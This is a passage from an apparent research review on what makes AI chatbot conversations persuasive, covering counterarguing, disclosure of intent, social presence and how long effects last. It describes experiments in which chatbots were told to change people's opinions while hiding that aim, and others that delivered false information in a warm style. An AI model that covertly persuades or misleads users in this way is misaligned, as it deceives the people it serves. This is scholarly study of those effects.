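### Contingency apart from volume

*Just the facts*, the follow-up to the 2024 study, suggests that a contingent reply must contain counterevidence. The conversations still worked when the AI was concise, and when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. Of the eight versions tested, the only one with no detectable effect on belief was the one in which the AI had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

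The model could still respond to each message in the version that failed, so responding is not enough without evidence. The concise version worked, which suggests that the model doesn't need to write a lot of text, at least for conspiracy theories. The study concludes that the conversations work mainly by giving facts that address each person's specific reasons. The evidence that facts matter is strong, but the evidence that they must address the person's own reasons is weaker, because all eight versions were conversations and none is known to have used facts that addressed somebody else's reasons.

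For political issues, the throughput experiment is evidence against this explanation. The slowed AI could still respond to every objection, yet it was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive. Being able to answer objections evidently did not make up for saying less, although a short reply may answer an objection less fully than a long one.

Current evidence does not show that adapting replies to what a person says increases persuasion beyond the effect of the amount of information provided. The best-controlled tests found no benefit, but they had people choose between prepared answers to common worries, which a text can address almost as well. Adapting replies can help most when a person raises an objection too unusual for an author to anticipate, as with the police at the Miami mall. Testing this would require two LLMs that make the same number of claims of similar quality, with only one taking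 account of what the person has said.

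## What the person does: thinking and arguing back

A person has to type an objection before an AI can answer it. Some psychological theories predict that typing the objection makes people easier to persuade, while others predict the opposite.

### Three ways that thinking could matter

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments (elaboration). On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as how attractive or expert the speaker seems. According to the model, attitudes formed through careful thought last longer, predict behaviour better and resist later persuasion, while changes that depend on superficial cues tend to fade (Sheen, 2025, *Durable attitude change using active processing*).

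In this model, careful thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive. Suppose an AI claims that the housing policy would cut rents by a tenth. Thinking this over will make someone more convinced if the AI cites a similar town where it happened, and less convinced if the figure comes from a builder's brochure.

A second theory, self-persuasion, is that people are especially convinced by reasons they state themselves. If the AI asks how cheaper homes might affect a resident's family, the resident may reply that their daughter could move back to the village. That reason may convince them more than any the AI could have written.

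Counterarguing has the opposite effect. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) defines it to include any thoughts that "dispute or are inconsistent with the persuasive argument". Someone who types three objections to the housing policy gives themselves reasons to keep opposing it.

| What the person does | Immediate change | Lasting change |
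|---|---|---|
| Thinks carefully about strong arguments | Larger | Fades slowly |
| Thinks carefully about weak arguments | Small or none | Little to fade |
| States reasons for the AI's position | Larger | Fades slowly |
| States objections to it | Smaller | Person may be harder to persuade later |
| Relies on cues, such as apparent expertise | Can be large | Fades quickly |

What people write therefore matters more than the act of writing. A persuasive chatbot usually argues against the person's view, so much of what the person types will defend that view. The biased writing assistants instead got people to write the AI's opinion, which changed their attitudes more than reading it did.

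### Whether conversation makes people think harder

Sheen argues that conversation should produce lasting change because people have to put their thoughts into words, respond to counterarguments and refine their reasoning. This argument assumes that people think harder in a conversation than when they read, and that the extra thinking favours the AI's position.

To test whether such conversations have lasting effects, Sheen had Americans discuss with GPT-3.5 whether to legalise the sale of kidneys. After stating their position, they could reply to the chatbot three times, and each of its messages was under 100 words. The conversations shifted attitudes, and some of the change remained after 18 weeks. Reflection alone did not cause the change, because the experiment included a control group who wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. However, no group read the same arguments as text,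 so the experiment cannot show that conversation made the change larger or more durable.

Sheen also found that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, whereas remembering the argument accurately made no difference. This counts slightly against the theory, since careful thought should also improve memory for the arguments, although people can keep a conclusion long after they have forgotten the reasons for it.

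Argyle and colleagues provide a better test because they compared conversations with messages. They found no clear difference, even though they had designed the direct conversation to make people think, with counterarguments and follow-up questions. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that the researchers mapped the core arguments in every message and found the same ones in all the treatments. Weaker content in the conversations is therefore unlikely to have hidden a benefit of taking part.

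This result does not show which premise failed. A few minutes of chat may not make people think much harder than a good paragraph does, or the extra thinking may produce as many objections as reasons to agree. Even the motivational interviews, which relied on self-persuasion, did poorly, so avoiding a direct argument was evidently not enough. The experiments measured only immediate change, so they did not test the model's prediction about lasting change. The researchers allow that elaboration might work better over months or years.

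The second experiment in *Just the facts* tested more directly whether people need to reply at all for an AI to reduce their belief in a conspiracy. It compared a conversation with GPT-5.2 (336 people) with a single message that the model had tailored to the person's stated belief (364 people). A control group of 203 discussed an unrelated subject. According to the paper, the reduction in belief held up when a single message replaced the conversation. So a tailored message, which the researchers did not test in 2024, can also reduce belief.

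Everyone in that experiment, including the people who got a single message, had already written down their theory and the evidence for it. Setting out their reasons may have prepared them for the rebuttal, but those who got a single message did not need to argue with the AI afterwards.

### Deep canvassing by humans and by AI

Deep canvassing is an attempt to use self-persuasion in political campaigns. A canvasser asks a voter how they feel about an issue, listens without judging, tells a story from their own life and invites the voter to do the same. For example, a voter who remembers being treated as an outsider may come to see immigrants differently, even if the canvasser cites no statistics.

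In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported three field experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 American voters. In the first experiment, conversations that used only arguments did not change attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants, but conversations that also included an exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, or about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25.

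The British study found the opposite for AI models, which persuaded people most with facts and least with deep canvassing. People also wrote more messages to the GPT models that used deep canvassing, so writing more did not go with being persuaded more.

AI deep canvassing moved people by roughly 7 pp, based on the published averages. In the third experiment, attitudes after deep canvassing averaged 68.2, about 3.4 points below the average of the eight strategies, and the average conversation moved people by about 10.6 pp. GPT-4.5's 200-word message moved people by 6.9 pp. The comparison is imprecise because the conversations used several models, but a conversation in which the AI mostly asks and listens seems to have little advantage over a short text.

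These results may be consistent with the field experiments. A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, and a canvasser on a doorstep can't produce 20 figures on demand, so "arguments only" is a much weaker treatment when a human delivers it. Kalla and Broockman were also trying to reduce prejudice, while the British study measured views on policies. And if people's own reasons persuade them slowly, ratings taken right after a chat would miss some of the effect. AI deep canvassing was weak compared with other AI strategies, but its immediate effect of about 7 percentage points was larger than the human canvassers' effect months later.

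### Arguing less with an AI

People may argue differently depending on whether they think their partner is human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. In fact, an LLM wrote the replies to both groups, with instructions to argue against each person's initial view.

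Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. Tomaino suggests that people get some satisfaction from changing another person's mind and see little point in arguing with a partner whose mind they can't change. Arguing leads people to come up with more reasons for their original view, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade.

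The researchers tested this explanation by changing how much people had to gain from arguing. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI's advantage over the supposed human shrank. The same happened when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The AI lost its advantage, Tomaino reports, when participants received a message they could not answer.

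These variations are better evidence than transcripts alone, because the researchers changed the incentive to argue and persuasion changed as predicted. But the variations may have changed other things too. For example, someone who learns that an AI can be talked out of its position may also see it as less of an authority. Tomaino reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much of an AI's persuasiveness they could explain.

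The effect may also depend on the subject. The AI label did not help in two experiments on conspiracy or other unfounded beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues found that a human label persuaded more, with no clear difference in counterarguing. People may give up an argument about exercise more readily than one about a belief they care about.

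Even if people argue less with an AI than with a human, this would not by itself explain why conversation persuades more than text. For example, a one-way message might move people by 8 points, whoever they think wrote it, and arguing back might reduce that effect by 1 point with an AI and 3 points with a human. A conversation with the AI would then move people by 7 points and one with the human by 5, both less than the message.

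Reduced arguing could produce a conversational advantage only if people raised fewer objections when talking to an AI than when reading a text. They might, because readers can object silently and nobody answers them. But Tomaino and Jung mainly compared supposed partners rather than conversation with text, so we can't tell from that comparison whether they do.

### Revealing the chatbot's purpose

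If people are less guarded with an AI, telling them that it is meant to change their minds should make them more guarded. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 UK adults, using 60 policy issues on which AI had been especially persuasive in the British study. Each participant had a conversation of two to six turns with the same GPT-5.6 chatbot, which presented facts and evidence for a policy.

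One group saw no notice about the chatbot. Another saw a prominent label saying it was an AI. The third saw the same label and a card saying that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and not to tell them it was doing so. The card included the text of those instructions.

| Notice | Average change in attitude | People who wrote explicit disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
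| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The table shows the change from the first rating to the second, since every group had a persuasive conversation. The AI label made almost no difference, probably because 98% of the people who saw no notice already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Disclosing the intent to persuade cut the effect roughly in half.

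One possible reason is that people do not think an AI is trying to persuade them, as the marketing researcher Zakary Tormala suggests in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*. In the British disclosure experiment, however, even participants who saw no notice leaned slightly towards agreeing that their partner was trying to persuade them (about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7).

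People who learned about the intent also reported more counterarguing, such as looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments. They scored 0.49 points higher than the AI-label group on a 7-point scale. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0), so they did not resist by leaving early.

The increase in written disagreement is too small to explain the weaker persuasion. About 8 more people in every hundred expressed disagreement than with the AI label alone. Even if all of them had changed their views by 0 points instead of 13, the average change would have fallen by only about 1 point (0.08 × 13), whereas the estimated loss was 6.83 points. The count relied on a list of phrases such as "not convinced", so it must have missed some disagreement, but it would have had to miss most of it for disagreement to explain the loss.

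Silent objections could explain more, and the published figures allow a rough check. For counterarguing to account for the whole loss, its effect would have to be:

6.83 points of attitude / 0.49 points of counterarguing ≈ 14 points of attitude for each point of counterarguing

Among people in the same group who started with the same attitude, counterarguing scores had a standard deviation of about 1.44. If each point of counterarguing shifted attitudes by 14 points, that alone would give their second attitude ratings a standard deviation of about 20 (1.44 × 14). The actual standard deviation was 19.4, so counterarguing would have to explain practically all the differences between these people's ratings, which is implausible. Counterarguing probably explains only part of the loss, unless the scale measured it badly.

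Distrust may explain some of the rest. People who knew the chatbot's purpose rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot. Someone who distrusts the source of a figure on rents can ignore the figure without thinking of an objection to it. The card also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, which might have put people off more than the aim itself.

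The order of the questions is also a problem. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing after people had rated the policy again, so someone who noticed that their opinion had barely moved may have concluded that they had been arguing in their head. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish a causal chain.

A warning about political bias has a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message stating that the model was biased against the person's party reduced persuasion by 28%, and in the transcripts, people who saw it pushed back more. But the warning also gave people a reason to distrust the chatbot, so it is again unclear whether persuasion fell because they argued more or because they trusted the chatbot less.

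The conspiracy experiments in *Just the facts* had a different result. The researchers told 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to another 131 as a debate. Neither change substantially weakened the effect. The researchers calculated that they would need groups of 150 for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect. Their groups were only slightly smaller, so they would probably have detected a loss as large as the one in Britain.

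The strength of the arguments could explain this difference. A specific rebuttal, such as an explanation of why so many police came to the Miami mall, may hold up even when a suspicious person examines it. Facts in favour of a housing policy are easier to dismiss once people know the chatbot had instructions to pick one side. This would fit the elaboration likelihood model, in which scrutiny hurts only weak arguments. But the British card disclosed much more than the conspiracy experiment did, and that alone might account for the different results.

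### Whether long, fast replies crowd out objections

An AI might also make it harder to argue back by raising more claims than a person can answer. In the contest with expert persuaders, the unrestricted AI made nearly six claims per reply, while the slowed-down AI made about two. The slowed-down AI's delays also gave people more time to think of objections.

Some details of the contest fit this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 pp at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 pp at the 75th). People who know less have fewer objections ready. The lead was also larger among people who initially favoured the policy less (8.7 pp compared with 3.7 pp), who presumably had more to object to.

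Both results have other explanations. People who know little about an issue are more likely to find the AI's facts new, and people who start out opposed to the AI's position can move further toward it.

People in a typed conversation can also take as long as they like to read and answer, however fast the AI replies. In *Just the facts*, instructions that roughly halved the length of the AI's replies did not substantially weaken the effect, although shorter replies should have left people with less to rebut. In the disclosure experiment, the chatbot's messages were about equally long in all three groups, but twice as many people disagreed openly when they knew its purpose, so people can evidently object when they have a reason to.

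### Thinking without arguing

If people argue less with an AI, they might also be accepting what it writes without much thought. According to the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes formed this way should fade quickly. But some of the attitude changes from AI conversations have lasted for weeks, so a lack of thought is unlikely to fully explain them.

Someone can also think carefully without arguing. A tenant might check the AI's figures on rents against their own experience, find them believable and reply "fair enough". The transcript would contain no objection and little sign of effort, so a lack of counterarguing is poor evidence that the person was not thinking.

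A lasting change of opinion doesn't prove careful thought either. Someone who never hears about kidney markets again has little reason to change their mind back, however casually they formed their new opinion. The people who answer a later survey may also differ from those who drop out, and only 350 of Sheen's 632 participants remained after 18 weeks.

The conspiracy experiments contain stronger evidence that people weigh what they read. In the version of the conversation that failed in *Just the facts*, the AI told people that their theory was false but gave no evidence. If people had deferred to the AI, that version should have worked about as well as the normal conversation.

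## Social presence and human-likeness

People who want evidence from an AI may still judge it partly by who seems to be presenting it. A chatbot answers at once, refers back to what the person wrote and often thanks them for a good point. If this makes the exchange feel like talking to a person, people may believe the chatbot's figures on rents, for example, more readily than the same figures in a leaflet.

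### Contact without a face, and a face without contact

John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie introduced the idea of social presence in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* (1976), which compared phone calls and video links with meetings in person. They defined it as how prominent the other person is in an exchange, and how prominent the relationship becomes as a result. They regarded it as a quality of the medium, so a video link had more of it than a phone call. They measured it by having people rate each medium on scales such as cold to warm and impersonal to personal. Chatbot researchers usually treat social presence as the user's feeling, and ask how strongly people agree that they had a sense of human contact.

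Anthropomorphism, or crediting a machine with human traits, is a judgement about the machine itself. Researchers measure it by asking people how human-like the machine seems or whether it appears to have a mind. Ballot and colleagues, for example, asked people whether their AI "could have chosen not to respond in this way".

Suppose a council puts a chatbot about its housing policy on its website. The chatbot has no name or picture and is labelled as a computer program. A resident mentions that their daughter has asthma, and two messages later the chatbot brings this up while discussing traffic fumes. The resident may feel that somebody is paying attention (high social presence) without believing that the program has a mind (low anthropomorphism). On another page, a cartoon builder with big eyes and a cheerful name stands beside a list of the policy's benefits. Visitors may well describe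 the builder as friendly, but it never answers them, so they get little sense of contact.

People sometimes see unflattering human traits in a chatbot. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments in which participants dismissed the AI as naive or gullible. One complained that it interpreted everything "as sunshine and rainbows". The researchers call this negative anthropomorphism. It gives people a reason to reject an argument, so a chatbot that seems more human may become less convincing.

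How human a chatbot seems also depends on the user. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich, 2025), 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games for 10 minutes a day over 21 days. People who wanted more social connection anthropomorphised the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported that it affected their relationships more. The study was not about persuasion, but it matters for studies that are, because loneliness or sociability might make people both see a chatbot as human-like and be more persuaded by it.

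### How a sense of company could change a belief

In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and several colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers. In one experiment, people rated a computer more highly when they entered their evaluation on that computer than when they entered it on another one, as if they were being polite to it. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) explains such results with the theory that cues such as natural language trigger habits people learned with other humans, even though they know they are using a machine. Hruschka and Appel add that people may have become less likely to confuse computers with humans since the theory first appeared.

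These habits could affect persuasion through politeness. Someone who types "good point" to avoid being rude may also rate the housing policy slightly higher afterwards, without being convinced. Liking could have a more lasting effect, because people tend to give more credit to arguments from someone they like.

Social contact can also make people more resistant. Ballot and colleagues draw on politeness theory, which holds that correcting someone threatens their wish for approval and their wish to make up their own mind. A resident who has told a neighbour that the new homes will ruin the village loses face by backing down, but may not mind admitting a mistake to a machine. On this view, a conversation should be more persuasive when it feels less social.

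People also make quick assumptions about what machines are good or bad at, which S. Shyam Sundar and other researchers call the machine heuristic. A favourable version is that machines are objective and accurate. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* (2026) describes the negative version, that machines are mechanical, incapable of subjective judgement and unable to detect emotions. Someone with the favourable assumption might accept a chatbot's rent figures without checking them, while someone with the negative one might ignore its argument about what cheaper homes would mean for their family. A human-like manner could weaken both assumptions, so it might make a chatbot more persuasive when it argues about family life and less persuasive when it cites statistics.

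### The same words from a human or an AI

Researchers can test part of this by keeping the words the same and changing what people believe about who wrote them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, did this with static messages, and three other teams did it with live conversations in which an AI always wrote the replies:

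| Study | What people received | How much more the human label persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | One message about a US policy | 1.0 point out of 100 (95% interval −0.8 to 2.9) |
| Chen and colleagues | A conversation about immigration | 0.00 points on a five-point scale (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Boissin and colleagues | A conversation about a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief | No significant difference |
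| Ballot and colleagues | A conversation about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | 5.9 points out of 100 (2.6 to 9.2) |

Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others. The interval around the estimated effect of the label is narrow. An effect at the edge of the interval, 0.065 points, would equal about 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and would be less than a fifth of the chatbot's overall effect of 0.363 points. After five weeks, the difference between the two groups was still only 0.018 points. However, the experiment would have missed some of the label's effect if many people did not believe the chatbot when it said it was human.

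Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they would talk to an AI and others that they would talk to an "expert". They separately varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other unfounded claims by about 5. Neither the label nor the tone significantly affected these results.

In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly implied that their partner was human, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. If a label works only on those who believe it, a true effect of 3 points would have shrunk to between 1.4 points (if only the 45% believed it) and 2.4 points (if everyone but the 21% did). The result stayed the same when the researchers left out people who had detected the AI. The data also strongly favoured a simpler model that left out the label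 and tone over one that included them. But "expert" suggests authority as well as humanity, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

Ballot and colleagues got a very different result with 554 British and American adults. Belief fell by 7.1 points when people thought they were debating an AI, and by about 12.9 when they thought their opponent was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human label believable, the researchers added typing delays, occasional spelling mistakes and "office hours".

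They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left an unusually trusting group. A rough calculation suggests that this alone does not explain the gap. The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that 182 people remained in the human-label group. If the label had no effect, all 269 people in that group should have averaged the same 7.1-point fall as the AI-label group. Since the 182 averaged 12.9, the beliefs of the excluded 87 would have had to strengthen by about 5 points:

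(269 × 7.1 − 182 × 12.9) / 87 ≈ −5 points

A rise that large is unlikely, given that belief rose by only 0.8 points in a control group that discussed the fire department.

The reasons people gave for their reactions contradict the favourable machine heuristic. They rated the supposed AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and as more threatening to their freedom and self-image. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the labels (3.86 of 5.88 points). However, people rated neutrality after the debate, and those who had changed their minds may have been more willing to call their partner neutral.

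Ballot and colleagues suggest two main reasons why they found an effect when Boissin and colleagues did not. People may care more about who is talking when the subject is their own health, and public opinion of AI may have become more negative between the two experiments. The tone of the replies is another possible reason. The researchers had a second model rewrite every reply, including those labelled as AI, to sound more human, which made them less polite. People might accept bluntness from a journalist but find it odd in a chatbot.

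### Openness to an argument from an AI

In the experiments in *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave all participants the same argument against their own position, such as a case against vaccination for someone who supported it. People were more receptive when they believed an AI had written it, and more willing to share it or look for further information. According to Stanford GSB, they also felt less hostile towards the other side.

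Most of these outcomes come before a change of mind and may not lead to one. A resident may read an AI's case for new homes, send it to a friend and still oppose the policy. The participants also read a fixed message. They thought AI was less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human. That may be easier to believe about a single text than about a chatbot that has disputed someone's beliefs for three rounds, which could be why Ballot and colleagues' participants saw the AI as less neutral.

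Being persuaded can also affect what people believe about the source. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the published version of the debate study by Salvi and colleagues, reports that people who thought they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position than those who thought they had debated a human (95% interval 3% to 83%). The researchers did not assign these beliefs and asked about them only after the debate. Some people may have been persuaded because they thought they were debating an AI, while others may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because they had been persuaded.

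A label can also change how people rate a message without changing how much it persuades them. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes earlier research in which people rated AI-written vaccine messages above real CDC messages when they did not know the source. When they knew, they preferred the CDC messages and reported less trust in the AI's. Gallegos and colleagues measured attitudes and found that the messages moved people by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made little difference, even though 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

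In the same experiment, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Chatbot users usually know they are talking to an AI, so beliefs about the source may differ between conversation and text. But telling readers that an AI had written the message changed its effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (−1.7 to 2.0). Knowing that the source is an AI is therefore unlikely to produce a 3-point advantage by itself, unless it matters much more in conversation. It did for Tomaino and Jung's participants, who argued back less with a supposed AI, but two of the three conversation experiments in the table found no such effect.

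### Changing the chatbot's manner

People can know that a chatbot is an AI and still respond to how it talks. Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each chose one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. In a Penn State University report on the study, Liao gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

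People trusted the more conversational assistant more. The researchers attributed this to a weaker negative machine heuristic, meaning that people were less inclined to think of the assistant as a cold mechanism. Conversational style has no bearing on whether a claim such as "ginger cures cancer" is true. Some participants also had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Those who clicked it found the information less credible, but a small warning icon did not reduce their trust.

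The experiment shows that a conversational tone can raise trust in false information, but not that back-and-forth conversation does, because each person sent only one prompt and a leaflet could use the same tone. The main outcome was also how credible people found the information, not whether they changed an earlier opinion. Someone could find the ginger claim more credible than they otherwise would and still choose chemotherapy.

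Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer to measuring belief. They asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested answers, three of which were wrong. Some people had a neutral chatbot, while others had one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". People could check any answer on the web.

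People who used the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who used the neutral one. The researchers produced the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones, so better information cannot explain the difference. Warmth can therefore affect what people accept as true, at least when they have no strong view, but the result may not carry over to topics such as housing or immigration, where people already hold opinions. The neutral chatbot scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so ordinary chatbots may already have much of any advantage warmth provides.

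Hruschka and Appel tested whether a chatbot's friendly manner affects how well it changes political opinions. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, a chatbot argued against each participant's most extreme view on topics such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version was firm and direct, while another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group had a pleasant chat about a non-political topic.

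People who had argued with a chatbot ended up with less extreme views than the control group. The receptive, listening version also made them feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them and more aware of the limits of their own knowledge. The researchers had predicted that this version would also moderate views more than the firm one, but the extra benefits they emphasise are in feelings and openness. This agrees with *Just the facts*, in which removing the AI's rapport-building did not weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs.

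### Faces, voices and avatars

In January 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Yuan Sun, Jin Chen and Sundar ran an advertising experiment with 414 adults that separated a chatbot's human-like appearance from its interactivity. According to a summary by the Institute for PR, they gave the chatbot either a human-like or a machine-like profile, made it more or less interactive, and had it present a product through a story or through facts and statistics.

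Interaction made people like the advertisement more and increased their intentions to act on it, even without a human-like profile. Attitudes were most favourable towards an interactive, machine-like chatbot that told a story, and least favourable towards a less interactive, human-like one that listed facts. The stories also made people less aware that the advertiser was trying to persuade them, so the most favourable result may owe more to the story than to the machine-like profile. People can also like an advertisement without changing their minds about the product.

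Chen and colleagues compared a text chatbot with video of a real person, which provides far more human cues but no chance to reply. In a three-minute video, a teacher described undocumented students who had excelled at school but could not afford college. The video raised support for the immigration policies by 0.349 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.363 for the chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .60). In a second experiment on three issues, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did slightly better than a chatbot (by 0.059 points, p = .018).

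These results show that a one-way message can match a conversation with a chatbot, but they do not isolate the effect of a human face, because the videos and chatbots differed in content as well as format. The researchers had also chosen the teacher's video because it had worked very well before, and had told the chatbot to build rapport and listen actively, a weak strategy for AI in the British study.

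A voice adds human cues without a face. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people had phone conversations in which a lifelike AI tried to change their view on a political topic. The AI was randomly given a male or a female voice, with the same instructions for both. Overall, it was equally persuasive with either voice, but it did worse with a female voice when it argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes. Listeners apparently applied a social prejudice to a synthetic voice, much as Nass's theory predicts. Because all the conversations were by phone, the study cannot show whether an AI persuades better by voice than in writing.

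Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI. Students who spoke used more words, repeated themselves more and covered a wider range of ideas than those who typed. This could help or hinder persuasion, because someone who talks more freely reveals more worries for the AI to address but may also think of more objections.

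*Future You* (2025) compared text, voice and an animated avatar, though not for persuasion. People talked with an AI that played their future self, which was meant to make them feel more connected to that self. The psychological and emotional outcomes were equivalent in all three formats, although text conversations concentrated on careers (52.6%) while voice and avatar conversations dealt more with family and the meaning of life. If a voice and a face add little even to a conversation about someone's own future, they may also add little to a persuasive one about housing policy, but this has not been tested.

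### From conversation to belief, link by link

For social presence to explain why conversation persuades more than text, several things must be true together. A conversation must make people feel more presence than a text does, presence must increase their trust, and trust must change their beliefs. If nothing else connects these steps, the effect of the whole chain is the product of its links:

Effect through presence = (conversation → presence) × (presence → trust) × (trust → belief)

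Presence can have a clear effect on trust and still contribute little to persuasion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation raises presence by 0.5 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of presence raises trust by 0.3, and that each standard deviation of trust changes attitudes by 0.2. Multiplying these gives an attitude change of 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 20. To produce the whole British advantage of about 3 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, three equally strong links would each have to be about 0.53.

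Conversation plausibly creates a sense of social presence, but the evidence is mostly indirect. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) compared goal-setting chatbots of increasing sophistication. More sophisticated chatbots were associated with a stronger sense of social presence and, through it, slightly greater commitment to the goals (an indirect effect of 0.02, with a 90% interval from 0.01 to 0.03). The analysis did not compare a chatbot with a text. The researchers also ran it after seeing their main results and did not assign presence at random, so people who were already committed may have enjoyed the conversation more. They also warn that working out goals with an LLM might reduce people's intention to act on them.

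Trust is a better supported explanation, although the studies often leave out social presence. Liao and Sundar found that a conversational tone increased trust. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people found information more credible, and were worse at detecting its errors, when it came in a conversational format rather than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. These effects don't require people to see the AI as human. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, among people who knew they were debating an AI, those who attributed more agency to it did not change their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.02).

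The step from trust to belief is the hardest to establish, because people also tend to trust whoever changed their minds. The best way to test it is to reduce trust on purpose. DiGiuseppe and Robison did roughly this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. The stronger version of the warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. That drop is probably too small to explain the whole loss of persuasiveness, unless people's trust in that particular conversation fell much further.

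People's feelings about an AI and its persuasiveness can move in opposite directions. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down and shortened its replies, people found it more human-like but it persuaded them less. Ischen's participants liked a chatbot more when the exchange felt more two-way, but thought worse of the brand it recommended. In the contest with expert persuaders, the humans said they relied mainly on stories, values or listening in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those where they relied on information. The persuaders chose their own strategies, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one, but it offers no sign that rapport gave them an advantage.

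People can also find an AI sociable without finding it human. Participants in the fundraising experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers, and gave more money after talking to it. If these ratings are accurate, the AI had an advantage in rapport as well as in arguments and information, and the experiment does not show which advantage led people to give more.

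Social presence might matter more for whether people talk to an AI than for what they believe afterwards. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot made people more willing to have another conversation with an AI or a human who disagreed with them. A friendly manner could therefore increase persuasion by bringing people back, even if it adds little to any one conversation.

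## How long the effect lasts and how many people it reaches

Most of these experiments measure the persuasive effect on people who have just finished a single conversation. A campaign's total influence also depends on how many people start a conversation, how long they stay, how often they come back and how much of the change lasts. For one conversation per person, a rough formula is:

Total lasting change = people offered a conversation × share who complete it × persuasive effect × share of the effect that lasts

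Suppose a council offers 10,000 residents a chat about its housing policy, and 2% complete it. If their attitudes move by 10 points on average and 40% of that change lasts, the total lasting change is 10,000 × 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 800 points, or 0.08 points per resident. Getting twice as many people to complete the chat would increase the total as much as making the chatbot twice as persuasive.

### How much of the change remains

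In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, so a change of 10 percentage points would have shrunk to about 4.

The contest between AI and expert humans had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 of the 4,055 people who had discussed policy issues rated them again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations:

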